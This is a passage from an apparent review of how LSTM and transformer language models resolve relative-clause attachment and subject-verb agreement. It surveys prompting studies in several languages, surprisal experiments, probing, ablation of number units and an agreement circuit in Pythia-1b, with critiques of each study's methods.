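The network may also contribute more than recency. Jian and Manning (2026), in *Humans and transformer LMs*, followed small GPT-2 models through training and found that they distinguished broad classes of verbs before, or at the same time as, individual verbs within a class. The models separated verbs like "give", which take "to" and a recipient, from verbs like "walk", which take "to" and a place, before they learned how "give" differs from "sell". A simple model based on word counts learned in the opposite order. If transformers tend to learn general patterns first, they might also learn a general attachment preference before exceptions for particular nouns. Jian and Manning did not test attachment, however.

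### An experiment to separate the explanations

Filtered training can also separate two causes that occur together in ordinary text. Leong and Linzen (2024) did this in *Manipulating language models' training data to study syntactic constraint learning* for English verbs that sound wrong in the passive, as in "one hour was lasted by the meeting". A learner might avoid such sentences because "last" is common in the active and never appears in the passive, or because its meaning doesn't suit the passive, since the meeting doesn't affect the hour. Leong and Linzen edited the training text to reduce the number of passives for one verb and to give another verb the kinds of subject and object that usually occur with passives. They found that frequency and meaning each contributed independently, and that neither fully explained the difference between verbs.

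Attachment needs the same treatment. Starting from Spanish Wikipedia, a researcher could change the share of high attachment and leave nearly everything else alone. When the two nouns differ in number, changing the verb and any adjective that agrees with it is enough: "los sobrinos del maestro que estaba" attaches low, and "los sobrinos del maestro que estaban" attaches high. The researcher would train many networks at each share and fit their scores to

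score = b · log((1 − h) / h) + c

Here b measures how closely the networks follow the proportions in the text, and c is the preference that remains when high and low attachment are equally common. The predictions below use base 2 and an invented value of 0.5 for a recency bias.

| Share attaching high | Text only (b = 1, c = 0) | Recency only (b = 0, c = 0.5) | Both (b = 1, c = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
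| 37% | 0.77 | 0.50 | 1.27 |
| 50% | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 63% | −0.77 | 0.50 | −0.27 |

When high attachment makes up its natural share of the text, 37 per cent, all three accounts predict a preference for low attachment, so Davis and van Schijndel's result can't distinguish between them. At 63 per cent, the text account predicts a clear preference for high attachment, while the recency account still predicts low.

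A positive c could still come from a recency preference that the networks learned from other constructions. A researcher could test this by removing all the clear cases of attachment from the training text, as Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld did with combined modifiers, and then varying how prepositional phrases attach in the remaining text. If the networks' preference changed with the prepositional phrases, it would be at least partly learned. Training English networks with the same shares would show whether something else about Spanish, such as articles that mark number, accounts for the weaker low-attachment preference there.

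In this experiment, a network trained mostly on high attachment might correctly match "was boring" to "boy" in the blocked-noun sentences just because it had learned to choose the farther noun. The test would be informative only if the network also chose the nearer noun in sentences where grammar rules out the farther one.

Dai and colleagues trained 270 small models, so an experiment on this scale is feasible. It should include both LSTMs and transformers, trained on identical text. If c were large in the LSTMs and close to zero in the transformers, the recurrent design would be the likely cause.

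## How transformers and large language models resolve attachment

The attachment results described so far come from LSTMs. A transformer can access both nouns directly when it processes the verb, so it should be less likely to lose information about the farther one. Researchers have tested existing transformers by asking chat models (language models trained further as assistants) which noun a relative clause describes, and by comparing the probabilities that models assign to words. In English, the chat models favour the nearer noun, as people do. In other languages, the results vary widely between models, and even between tests of the same model.

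### Five chat models in six languages

Lee and colleagues gave five chat models (Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, Meta's Llama 3 70B, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o) the sentences from Hemforth and colleagues' questionnaires. Each language had 32 sets of four sentences. One English set includes "the relative of the actor who drank hated the cameraman" and a version with the longer clause "who too frequently drank". In the other two versions, the cameraman hates the relative, so the ambiguous phrase is the object. The sentences were already available in English, Spanish, French and German. For Japanese and Korean, GPT-4o translated the English sentences and native speakers refined the translations.

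Each model was prompted to identify the relative clause and then the person it modifies, and to give the "correct or most likely correct answers". The table shows the percentage of cases in which each model chose the farther noun.

| Model | English | Spanish | French | German | Japanese | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.9 | 48.0 | 54.3 | 65.1 | 54.8 | 1.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 22.7 | 88.5 | 81.1 | 93.4 | 51.7 | 13.0 |
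| GPT-3.5 | 27.6 | 81.0 | 79.2 | 69.5 | 33.3 | 12.0 |
| GPT-4o | 0.8 | 21.9 | 26.6 | 26.6 | 69.7 | 3.6 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.8 | 39.1 | 44.0 | 45.9 | 60.0 | 0.0 |

All five models preferred low attachment in English. Three of them almost never chose the farther noun, a far stronger preference than English readers have. In Spanish, the rate of high attachment ranged from 21.9 per cent for GPT-4o to 88.5 per cent for Gemini. Gemini and GPT-3.5 preferred high attachment, which no Spanish LSTM in Davis and van Schijndel's experiment had done, so a rule of always choosing the nearest noun can't explain their answers.

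The position of the phrase also affected the models as it affects people. The published regression, which pools the five models, implies a high-attachment rate of about 70 per cent for a typical Spanish item with a long clause when the phrase was the object, and 46 per cent when it was the subject. French and German showed similar differences, and English showed no significant one. Lee and colleagues also report that longer clauses made the models attach high more often, as they do with people, but in their regressions the effect of length is significant only in Japanese.

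The Japanese and Korean figures are much less reliable than the others. Lee and colleagues discarded every response that failed to identify the relative clause, which removed 57.81 per cent of the Japanese responses and 53.75 per cent of the Korean ones, but less than 5 per cent in each European language. (They put the overall loss at 13.68 per cent, but their six rates average about 20 per cent.) If each model answered all 128 sentences, this left only about 270 Japanese and 296 Korean answers, fewer than 60 per model on average. Claude 3 Opus supplied a disproportionate share of these answers because it was better at identifying the clauses. The remaining sentences may also be the easiest for the models to analyse.

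Some responses to Japanese and Korean sentences came back in English, so Lee and colleagues suspect the models were in effect translating the sentences into English and applying English preferences. This would explain the low attachment in Korean but not the Japanese results, where four of the five models chose the farther noun more than half the time. Lee and colleagues suggest the difference may arise because the models had less Korean text to learn from.

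### World knowledge in MultiWho

The same team then wrote MultiWho, a collection of new sentences that tests how general knowledge affects the choice (Lee, Scheinberg and colleagues, 2025, *Who Relies More on World Knowledge and Bias for Syntactic Ambiguity Resolution*). It has 1,728 sentences in English, Spanish, Russian, Chinese, Japanese and Korean, in sets of three. One set begins with the ambiguous "the doctor met the son of the man who had a beard". Changing "man" to "woman" favours the farther noun, "son", because few women have beards. Changing "son" to "daughter" instead favours the nearer noun, "man".

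Sixty-five native English speakers read the English sentences and answered questions such as "who had a beard?" by choosing one of the two nouns. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B answered the same kind of question with "1" or "2". The table shows the percentage of answers that chose the farther noun. The last row is 100 minus the published percentage of answers that followed the cue.

| English sentences | People | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B |
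|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cue | 26.8 | 15.4 | 19.7 | 15.7 |
| Cue favours the farther noun | 64.1 | 72.6 | 74.3 | 57.5 |
| Cue favours the nearer noun | 11.5 | 0.0 | 2.2 | 4.6 |

In Lee and colleagues' results, the models' accuracy was near-perfect only when the cue favoured the nearer noun. When it favoured the farther noun, the models followed it between 57.5 and 74.3 per cent of the time, and Llama did so less often than people. The paper's introduction nevertheless describes accuracy as near-perfect in both cases.

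The models were at least as sensitive to the cues as people were. When the cue favored the farther noun instead of the nearer one, high attachment rose by 53 percentage points for people and for Llama, by 72 for GPT-4o and by 73 for Claude. Claude and GPT-4o responded more strongly to general knowledge than people did, but they also had a stronger default preference for the nearer noun. They followed that preference about a quarter of the time even when the result made little sense.

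Lee and colleagues call the models rigid and treat people's departures from the cue as a sign of flexibility. For example, after reading "Mr. Johnson visited the baby of the mother who was in a stroller", participants often answered that the mother was in the stroller. Inattention, or a habit of choosing the nearer noun, would explain that answer at least as well as flexibility. The models also tended to go against the cue on the same sentences as people. All three models did so on 18 items, and on 11 of those, so did at least ten of the roughly 22 participants who saw each sentence.

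*Missing the cues*, a study of eight commercial models from the Claude 3, Claude 3.5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o families, makes nearly the opposite criticism. All eight strongly preferred low attachment in English when meaning favoured neither noun. When the nearer noun was implausible, the Claude 3.5 models often switched to the farther one, but the GPT models rarely did. In MultiWho, however, GPT-4o switched slightly more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Prompt wording or layout could explain this disagreement, since *Missing the cues* also reports that prompt format affected the models' preferences.

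### The order of the answers

Lee and colleagues conclude that, outside English, the MultiWho models preferred low attachment in every language, except for Llama in Russian. Llama in Spanish is a second exception in their figures. Averaged over three runs, it chose the farther noun for 56 per cent of the ambiguous sentences, compared with 40 per cent for GPT-4o and 25 per cent for Claude.

Each run listed the two possible answers in a different order: the order of the nouns in the sentence, the reverse, and a fixed random order. Lee and colleagues write that the models were generally consistent across the three. But the order often changed the results considerably. These are the percentages of high attachment for ambiguous Spanish sentences:

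| Model | Farther noun listed first | Farther noun listed second |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.6 | 37.5 |
| GPT-4o | 32.3 | 47.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.5 | 62.5 |

In 16 of the 18 combinations of model and language, the models chose the farther noun more often when it was the second answer. They apparently had a bias towards the second answer that was unrelated to attachment. Llama in Korean was one of the two exceptions. Reversing the order of the answers raised its rate of high attachment from 22.9 to 55.2 per cent, which reversed its apparent preference.

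Averaging over both orders removes most of this bias, so the averages are more reliable than any single run. The five-model study did not have this problem because its prompt did not list the answers.

### Surprisal in Italian and English

Kamerath and De Santo (2025), in *Investigating Syntactic Biases in Multilingual Transformers with RC Attachment Ambiguities*, measured surprisal instead of using prompts. Their Italian sentences include "Maria sentì la nonna delle ragazze che gridava gli insulti" (Maria heard the grandmother of the girls who was shouting insults). The singular verb "gridava" fits only the grandmother, and the plural "gridavano" fits only the girls. Half the sentences had a verb of perception such as "heard", which allows a pseudo-relative and should therefore encourage high attachment. The other half had verbs such as "worked with", which do not allow a pseudo-relative.

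They tested two Italian models (GePpeTto and AlBERTo) and three multilingual ones (multilingual BERT, XLM and XLM-RoBERTa). They also tested the multilingual models on two sets of English sentences. The ambiguous phrase belonged to the object in one set, as in "Jim saw the son of the doctors that was having dinner", and to the subject in the other, as in "the picture of the son of the doctors that was having dinner is old". Each set had 96 sentences, as did the Italian set.

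The table gives the estimated difference in surprisal between the verb that matches the farther noun and the verb that matches the nearer one. The signs are reversed from the published tables so that a positive number again means a preference for low attachment. The estimates are for the baseline type of main verb or noun, with standard errors in brackets. An asterisk marks statistical significance.

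| Model | Italian | English, object | English, subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual BERT | 0.52 (1.11) | 0.72 (0.52) | 2.48 (0.42)* |
| XLM | −0.32 (2.26) | 1.35 (0.68) | −1.51 (0.89) |
| XLM-RoBERTa | −0.08 (3.11) | −2.83 (0.59)* | −2.05 (0.51)* |
| AlBERTo | 0.20 (0.51) | not tested | not tested |
| GePpeTto | −0.17 (0.81) | not tested | not tested |

Kamerath and De Santo conclude that none of the models has an attachment preference in Italian, and that the type of main verb makes no difference. The experiment was too small to support either conclusion. Even for AlBERTo, which has the smallest standard error, a difference had to reach about 1.0 to be significant. The experiment would not have detected a preference as weak as the Spanish LSTMs' 0.211, and it probably would have missed one as strong as the English LSTMs' 0.77.

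In English, multilingual BERT favoured the nearer noun, while XLM-RoBERTa, unlike English readers, favoured the farther one. But XLM-RoBERTa's result may have little to do with attachment. In the examples that Kamerath and De Santo print, the farther noun is always singular and the nearer one plural, so "was" always indicates high attachment and "were" low. If the other sentences follow this pattern, a model that simply gave "was" a higher probability than "were" would appear to prefer high attachment. Davis and van Schijndel's larger set of sentences cancelled out any general preference for one verb form.

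All of these models except GePpeTto are masked models like BERT, so they also use the words after the verb. In "the son of the doctors that ___ having dinner", those words show that the missing word is almost certainly "was" or "were", but not which noun the clause modifies. The scores are therefore not directly comparable with an LSTM's.

The average surprisal of "was" and "were" is also implausibly high, at between 20 and 28. Even 20 corresponds to a probability of about one in a million if the logarithms are base 2, and much less if they are natural. With so much context, the two words should share nearly all the probability. Either the figures cover more than one word or the scoring method didn't suit masked models. The direction of a difference may still be informative, but its size can't be compared with the LSTM results.

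Some of the disagreement between models may be real, since von der Malsburg and Padó also found large differences between transformers in agreement attraction with relative clauses.

### Plausibility in Turkish

In Turkish, the relative clause comes before both nouns, and the lower noun comes before the higher one. A literal English version of one test phrase would be "from-reporters running-away model's bodyguard". Either the fashion model or the bodyguard could have run away, though the fashion model is more likely to avoid reporters. As in English, low attachment links the clause to the noun beside it, but in Turkish that noun is the first of the two instead of the last.

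Sercan Karakaş, in *Plausibility as Commonsense Reasoning*, tested 86 Turkish speakers and three language models on 40 such sentences. Half had a cue that favoured the higher noun, and half had a cue that favoured the lower. Both readings always remained possible, unlike in MultiWho, where the cue often made one reading very unlikely. Even so, the odds that people chose high attachment were about five times as great when the cue favoured it. Across sentences, their choices had a correlation of 0.85 with other people's ratings of how plausible each reading was.

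Instead of asking the models a question, Karakaş compared two short continuations of each sentence, one that stated the high reading and one that stated the low. If x is the sentence and y is a continuation made up of k tokens (words or pieces of words), its score is the average log probability per token:

s(y | x) = (1/k) · Σ log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

The model counts as choosing high attachment when s(high | x) is greater than s(low | x). The table shows the percentage of high-attachment choices.

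| | Cue favours the lower noun | Cue favours the higher noun | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 26.3 | 65.2 | +38.9 |
| Turkish GPT-2 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B-Turkish | 50 | 60 | +10 |
| Qwen3-30B | 90 | 70 | −20 |

None of the changes in the models' choices is statistically significant. For Qwen3, by far the largest of the three models, this means very little, because Karakaş tested it on only 20 sentences, ten of each kind. Even a change from three high choices out of ten to seven, about as large as the human effect, would not have been significant. The sizes of Qwen3's score differences did show a significant effect, but in the wrong direction, since on average it favoured high attachment more when the cue favoured low. The estimated effect was 5.74 natural-log units per token, but its true size is very uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.15 to 9.96.

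The scores also reflect influences other than attachment. If the high continuation contains more predictable words than the low one, a model will favour it whatever structure it gives the sentence. A tester could correct for this by scoring the same continuations after a neutral sentence and subtracting those scores. The experiment provides good evidence about Turkish speakers but only weak evidence about the models, because it lacks this correction and uses so few sentences.

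The conflict with MultiWho is therefore less serious than it looks. The MultiWho models were large chat systems answering direct questions with strong cues. Two of the three Turkish models were very small, and all three had to respond to subtle cues without being asked a question. Karakaş acknowledges that the test excluded the strongest systems for Turkish.

### Prompted answers and word probabilities

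GPT-4o took part in both of the studies by Lee and colleagues, so its answers show how much the method can matter. These are its percentages of high attachment on ambiguous sentences, with the MultiWho figures averaged over the three answer orders:

| Language | Five-model study | MultiWho |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.8 | 19.7 |
| Spanish | 21.9 | 39.9 |
| Japanese | 69.7 | 33.3 |
| Korean | 3.6 | 28.1 |

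In Japanese, GPT-4o preferred high attachment in one study and low in the other. The prompts may have contributed to this difference, though the sentences also differed and the first study discarded many of the Japanese answers. The five-model study used a prompt that resembled a grammar exercise, with technical terms and a request for the correct answer, while MultiWho simply asked who had the beard. English style guides advise writers to put a relative clause next to the noun it describes, so a model trained on such advice might treat the nearer noun as the correct answer in an exercise.

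Researchers call questions of the first kind metalinguistic prompts because they ask a model about language. Hu and colleagues' objection to asking models whether a sentence is grammatical applies here too, because the answer depends partly on what the model has learned about the term "relative clause". *Uniform Information Density and Syntactic Reduction* (2025) also cites Jennifer Hu and Roger Levy's 2023 critique of the method.

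A percentage of answers can also make a weak preference look strong. Suppose a model gives the nearer noun a probability of 0.6 and the farther noun 0.4 after every sentence. If the software always selects the more probable answer, the model will choose the farther noun 0 per cent of the time. If the software instead draws answers at random in proportion to their probabilities, the figure will be 40 per cent. The difference in surprisal between the two answers is the same in both cases:

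log₂(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.58 bits

GPT-4o's rate of 0.8 per cent in English could therefore come from a mild but consistent preference across sentences. This would also help explain why results change so much with the prompt. If most sentences are close to an even split, a small bias towards the second answer, or towards the noun that sounds correct, can change the outcome for many of them.

Measuring surprisal at the verb avoids these problems, but the result can be distorted if the model poorly retains the farther noun's number. Prompts don't have that weakness if both nouns agree with the verb in number.

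Prompting a model resembles giving a person a questionnaire, while measuring surprisal resembles measuring reading times. Fernández's Spanish speakers gave different results in those two tasks, so the Spanish LSTMs' weak preference for low attachment might resemble the human reading-time result, and Gemini's strong preference for high attachment might resemble the questionnaire result.

The existing studies can't confirm this because the LSTMs of 2020 and the chat models differ in design, size and amount of training text, the chat models were further trained as assistants, and researchers tested the two groups differently. Testing one model with both methods on the same Spanish nouns and clauses would show how much of the difference comes from the method. Llama 3 would be suitable because Meta has released its weights, so a researcher can calculate the probability of any word.

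### Disagreement about the human baselines

Similar answers from a model can count as human-like in one study and not in another. In the five-model study, Lee and colleagues list Spanish among the languages whose speakers prefer high attachment, but then compare the models with Hemforth's Spanish readers, who preferred low. By that standard, GPT-4o matched people in Spanish and Gemini did not. In MultiWho, the same team assumes that Spanish speakers prefer high attachment, so GPT-4o's low preference counts as a failure, and Gemini's answers in the five-model study would have counted as a success.

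Comparing each model's Spanish answers with its English ones largely avoids the problem, since most of the human studies found more high attachment in Spanish than in English. All five models in the first study chose the farther noun more often in Spanish, by between 21 and 66 percentage points. So did the three in MultiWho, by about 10 points for Claude, 20 for GPT-4o and 40 for Llama. MultiWho adapted its sentences to each culture, so differences in content might explain some of its gap, but the first study used translations of the same sentences.

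This is the most consistent result in the prompting studies, and it counts against the idea that these models apply an English preference unchanged to Spanish. It doesn't show why the models treat the two languages differently. They may have learned the difference from ordinary Spanish text, since even the LSTMs had a weaker low preference in Spanish than in English. But the prompted models' training text probably also includes research papers stating that Spanish speakers attach high. Such statements would have been much rarer in the Wikipedia text used to train the LSTMs.

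The human baseline is uncertain in Arabic as well. In 2024, Elsayed Issa and Noureddine Atouf prompted several transformers with Arabic relative clauses. According to Kamerath and De Santo, some of the models preferred low attachment, as earlier researchers had reported for Arabic speakers, and others had no preference. But Alsubhi, in *Resolving Relative Clause Ambiguity in Arabic*, studied speakers of Hijazi Arabic, a variety spoken in western Saudi Arabia, and concluded that the findings support predicate proximity, the preference for attaching a clause close to the main verb's phrase, which favours high attachment. If Arabic speakers do generally attach high, the models that preferred low attachment differ from people, even though they seemed human-like.

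More recently, Damom, Shormani and colleagues (2026), in *A generative-informed neuro-symbolic framework for syntactic ambiguity resolution*, trained AraBERT, an Arabic version of BERT, on phrases that people had labelled as high or low attachment. On new examples, it correctly identified 99.71 per cent of the high cases and 89.26 per cent of the low ones. It may have done better on high cases because they made up about 73 per cent of the labelled examples. The result shows that a transformer can learn to tell the two attachments apart from labelled examples, but not which attachment the model would favour without them.

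### The untested models of 2025 and 2026

The commercial chat models in these studies all date from 2024 or earlier. The most recent model in any of the preference tests is a July 2025 version of Qwen3-30B, which was tested on only 20 Turkish sentences. No published attachment test appears to cover the leading models of late 2025 and 2026.

The older results are a poor guide to those preferences. High attachment in Spanish fell from 81 per cent in GPT-3.5 to 22 per cent in GPT-4o, although both models came from the same company and received the same prompt. Materials for a much larger English test already exist. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (2026) uses 10,880 sets of three sentences, one ambiguous and the others with a meaning that favours one of the two nouns. It uses them to study models' internal states rather than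 their choices.

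## Whether models hold syntactic structure internally and use it

Agreement scores can't show how a network makes its choice, because each set of test sentences excludes only the shortcuts its designer thought of. In attachment tests, a network that builds both possible structures and ranks the low-attachment one higher can produce the same surprisals as a network that builds neither and links the verb to the nearest noun.

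Researchers therefore also use probes, interventions and priming tests to study what happens between a network's input and its output. Most of this work concerns agreement.

### Reading a feature from the state

A simple probe takes the network's state h at one word and computes, for example, the probability that the subject is plural:

P(plural | h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

Training adjusts only the probe's parameters, w and b, and leaves the network unchanged. Researchers then test the probe on sentences outside its training set. A more complex probe may extract more information from the network, but it may also learn to compute the answer itself.

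*Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers'* (Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema, 2017) trained recurrent networks to calculate bracketed sums such as 10 − (5 + 3) and used probes to find out which of two procedures they followed. After reading the 3, a network that worked out each bracket separately would hold 8, whereas one that kept a running total would hold 2. Probes for each procedure indicated that the networks did something close to keeping a running total.

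*Can LSTM Learn to Capture Agreement?* (2018) gives an example of networks holding information they fail to use. When networks trained to supply missing word endings in Basque produced a wrong ending, their states still largely contained the information needed for the right one.

### Correcting the number of the subject

In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) combined probes with an intervention. They trained probes to predict the verb's number from the state of Gulordava and colleagues' English LSTM at each word. Probes on the second layer's hidden state were right 90 per cent of the time when the LSTM went on to choose the right verb, but only 62 per cent when it went on to choose the wrong one.

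The researchers then trained a separate probe for each word position and tested it at all the others. Each sentence had five words between the subject and the verb, the third of which was an attractor. A probe trained at the subject worked poorly on later words, but probes trained on any of the words in between worked on the others in between. The LSTM therefore encodes number differently at the subject than at the words between the subject and the verb.

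In sentences where the LSTM chose the wrong verb, the probes were already less accurate at the subject, before any attractor appeared. After the attractor, their accuracy fell below chance, which suggests the LSTM's state now encoded the attractor's number instead of the subject's.

For the intervention, Giulianelli and colleagues stopped the network just after the subject and compared the probe's prediction with the correct number. They then moved the state a small step in the direction that reduced the probe's error E:

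h′ = h − 0.5 · ∂E/∂h

They made the same change to the memory cells and let the network process the remaining words normally. Accuracy on Gulordava's English test rose from 78.1 to 85.4 per cent on the real sentences and from 70.7 to 75.6 per cent on the nonsense ones. Before the intervention, the LSTM slightly favoured "suggest" after "an official estimate issued in 2003". Afterwards, if the published figures are natural logarithms, it gave "suggests" about twice the probability of "suggest".

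If the network had ignored the pattern the probe found, moving the state along it would not have changed the verb. But the test was small, and the network gained only three correct answers on 41 real sentences and 18 on 369 nonsense ones. The researchers also supplied the correct grammatical number, so the gain shows that the network uses this part of its state, not that it could have corrected its own errors.

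### A number unit across one sentence

In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Yair Lakretz and colleagues studied the same English LSTM, which has two layers of 650 units. They set each unit to zero in turn (ablation) and measured how often the network still chose the right verb. Removing a unit consistently brought accuracy close to chance on sentences with attractors for only two units. Removing unit 776 caused large drops only when the subject was plural, and removing unit 988 only when it was singular.

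| Sentence opening | Unit removed | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| the boy near the cars | 988 | 87.2 | 54.2 |
| the boys near the car | 776 | 92.0 | 48.0 |
| the boy near the cars kindly | 988 | 91.2 | 54.0 |
| the boys near the car kindly | 776 | 99.2 | 63.7 |
| Wikipedia sentences from Linzen and colleagues | 776 | 93.9 | 75.3 |

Each LSTM unit has a cell value C, which it updates at every word, and an output h:

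C(t) = f(t) · C(t−1) + i(t) · C̃(t)

h(t) = o(t) · tanh(C(t))

The forget gate f sets how much of the old value stays, and the input gate i sets how much of a proposed new value, C̃, enters. The output gate o sets how much of the result reaches the rest of the network. The numbers below are invented, but they follow the pattern that Lakretz and colleagues measured in unit 988 for a singular subject.

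| Word | Forget gate | Input gate | Proposed value | Cell value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| boy | 0.0 | 1.0 | −0.9 | −0.90 |
| near | 1.0 | 0.3 | −0.7 | −1.11 |
| the | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | −1.11 |
| cars | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 | −1.11 |

At "boy", the forget gate clears the old contents and the input gate lets in a negative value, which encodes a singular subject in this unit. At "near", the input gate is still slightly open. Lakretz and colleagues speculate that this delay in closing helps with compound nouns, in which the second noun carries the number. At "cars", the input gate is closed, so the plural noun does not change the cell value.

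The verb comes next, so the output gate opens and the unit outputs tanh(−1.11), or about −0.80. The unit's connections to singular verb forms have negative weights, so this negative output raises the score of "greets". Its connections to plural forms have positive weights, so the same output lowers the score of "greet".

For this to work, the input gate has to stay closed until the verb, however many nouns intervene. Lakretz and colleagues looked for units that might control the gate by training a regression to predict how many phrases are still open at each word. In "ten really ecstatic cousins of four teachers are quickly laughing", the count reaches six at "teachers" and drops to two at "are". The regression explained 85 per cent of the variation in the count, on sentences chosen so that the count did not simply increase with word position.

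Unit 1150, one of the units with the highest weights, stayed active from the subject to the main verb and dropped immediately afterwards, even when a relative clause with its own verb came between them. Its connections to the two number units were exceptionally strong. While active, it pushed their forget gates towards one and their input gates towards zero, which preserved the stored number.

This is good evidence that the LSTM tracks more than word order, because unit 1150 distinguishes the main verb from the verb of a relative clause. A network that just stored the number of the first noun, which is always the subject in the constructed sentences, would behave similarly, but it would still need to make this distinction. The evidence for unit 1150's controlling role is weaker. Removing a number unit brought accuracy down to chance, but removing unit 1150 alone didn't, so other units probably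 share its function.

Ten other units in the second layer of the same network encode a surface cue, the number of the most recent noun, and switch when an attractor appears. Lakretz and colleagues noticed that the two long-range units almost always held the subject's correct number even when the network chose the wrong verb, possibly because the ten short-range units outweighed them.

These units may also help to explain low attachment, since this LSTM was one of the five English networks in Davis and van Schijndel's attachment experiment. In "Andrew had dinner yesterday with the nephew of the teachers that was", both nouns follow the main verb, by which point unit 1150 has switched off. If the long-range units mainly track the number of the sentence's subject, the number of "nephew" would depend on short-range units, which switch to the number of "teachers" when that noun appears, so the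 network would favour the nearer noun. This is a conjecture, because Lakretz and colleagues did not test such sentences.

### Priming with relative clauses

The priming experiment that Kodner and Gupta criticised was a test of how similarly networks represent two types of sentence, X and Y. It measured how far a little extra training on X lowers the surprisal of Y:

A(Y | X) = surprisal of Y before training on X − surprisal of Y after it

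Prasad, van Schijndel and Linzen (2019), in *Using Priming to Uncover the Organization of Syntactic Representations*, ran the experiment on 75 LSTMs of different sizes. They used five types of relative clause, including the type in "the conspiracy that the employee welcomed divided the country" and a version without "that". They compared these with two types of sentence that had nearly the same words but no relative clause, such as "the conspiracy welcomed the employee and divided the country". Surprisal can fall further for unusual sentences because it starts higher, so they also subtracted the part of each change that the starting surprisal predicted.

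Besides the advantage for new sentences of the same type, Prasad and colleagues found that training on one kind of relative clause helped more with other kinds than with sentences joined by "and". Relative clauses primed each other more when both were passive, or when both included or both omitted "that", than when they shared neither feature. They describe this as a hierarchy that a linguist would recognise.

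They then repeated the test on untrained networks, which had never processed any text except the 20 priming sentences. The priming and test sentences share no nouns or verbs, so these networks could learn only from shared function words. The trained networks grouped clauses of the same type, and clauses that matched in having or lacking "that", more clearly than the untrained networks did. They did no better at grouping relative clauses as a whole. Prasad and colleagues suggest that the untrained networks separated this category by the absence of "and". The test therefore provides no good evidence that the trained networks have a general representation of "relative clause", which would be the most useful kind for attachment.

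Two further results weaken the case. The groupings were less distinct in networks trained on 20 million words than in those trained on 2 million. And networks in which object relative clauses were closer to other relative clauses were no better at agreement across object relative clauses.

Kodner and Gupta reproduced part of the hierarchy with scrambled priming sentences. The effect was 0.65 when the clauses matched in both voice and the presence or absence of "that", and 0.43 when they matched in neither. A later study, *Structural Persistence in Language Models* (2021), controlled for shared words and similar meanings and still found some priming in most models for most constructions. This makes a purely word-based explanation of priming less likely in general, but doesn't rule one out for the specific result about relative clauses.

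### Units shared between types of agreement

Transformers have far more units than these LSTMs, and any one construction affects many of them. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, borrowed a method from brain imaging to find the relevant ones. They applied it to seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters, using the 67 grammatical phenomena in BLiMP, each represented by 1,000 minimal pairs.

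For each phenomenon, they recorded the size of every unit's activation at the end of the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences and kept the 1 per cent of units that best distinguished the two. GPT-2 XL, for example, has 76,800 units (48 layers of 1,600), so each phenomenon has a set of 768. When they selected units separately from two halves of the sentence pairs, the two sets had between 63 and 95 per cent of their units in common, depending on the phenomenon, compared with about 1 per cent expected for two random sets.

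Setting these units to zero lowered accuracy on new pairs by an average of 7.6 percentage points, compared with 1.7 for the same number of random units. Accuracy fell most in Gemma 3 (20.9 points) and Mistral (12.7). In the other five models it fell by an average of 3.9 points, including only 0.8 in DeepSeek. In most of the models, then, these units contribute to the choice of sentence, but other units can largely replace them.

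Kryvosheieva and colleagues compared the sets of units for subject-verb agreement, agreement between a determiner and its noun ("these dogs"), and agreement between a word like "herself" and the noun it refers to. These sets shared between 15 and 23 per cent of their units with one another, but only 6 to 8 per cent with the sets for phenomena that don't involve agreement. Different types of agreement also shared units in Russian and Chinese. Across 57 languages, those with more similar syntax shared more of their units for subject-verb agreement.

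This supports the idea that different constructions partly share a representation, but it does not show what the shared units encode. A unit that reacts to any mismatch in number would appear in all three sets even if it played no part in identifying the subject. The method also needs an ungrammatical sentence in every pair, so it cannot locate units for ambiguous attachment, where both readings are grammatical.

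### An agreement circuit and its formation

Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, traced grammatical number from the subject to the verb in Pythia-1b, a transformer with about a billion parameters whose developers saved copies throughout training. They looked for a circuit, a small group of components that carry out a task together. They measured the model's preference for the correct verb by dividing its probability by that of the wrong verb and taking the logarithm. The average was 3.48 for openings such as "the key to the cabinet". If the logarithm is natural, this makes the correct verb about 32 times as probable as the wrong one.

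The circuit they found has 18 neurons (units in the layers' feed-forward parts) and one attention head (one of several attention operations that run in parallel in each layer). Ten of the neurons act at the subject and strengthen the information about its number. The head copies this information to the last word before the verb, where the other eight neurons raise or lower the probabilities of the verb forms.

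Yao and colleagues tested the circuit with two interventions. In one, they replaced its activations with their averages over many sentences, which removes the information about number. The measure fell from 3.48 to 0.76:

necessity = (3.48 − 0.76) / 3.48 = 78%

The correct verb was then only about twice as probable as the wrong one. In the other intervention, they ran "the key to the cabinet" but inserted the circuit's activations from "the keys to the cabinet". The measure fell to −2.29, which makes "are" about ten times as probable as "is", although the subject was still "key". Changing the subject itself would have moved the measure from 3.48 to −3.48, so

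sufficiency = (3.48 + 2.29) / (3.48 + 3.48) = 83%

They had found the circuit using only sentences with prepositional phrases, but it worked about as well for relative clauses.

| Test sentences | Necessity (%) | Sufficiency (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase | 78 | 83 |
| Subject relative clause | 86 | 89 |
| Object relative clause | 76 | 80 |
| Nothing between subject and verb | 67 | 78 |
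| Natural sentences from Wikipedia | 73 | 82 |

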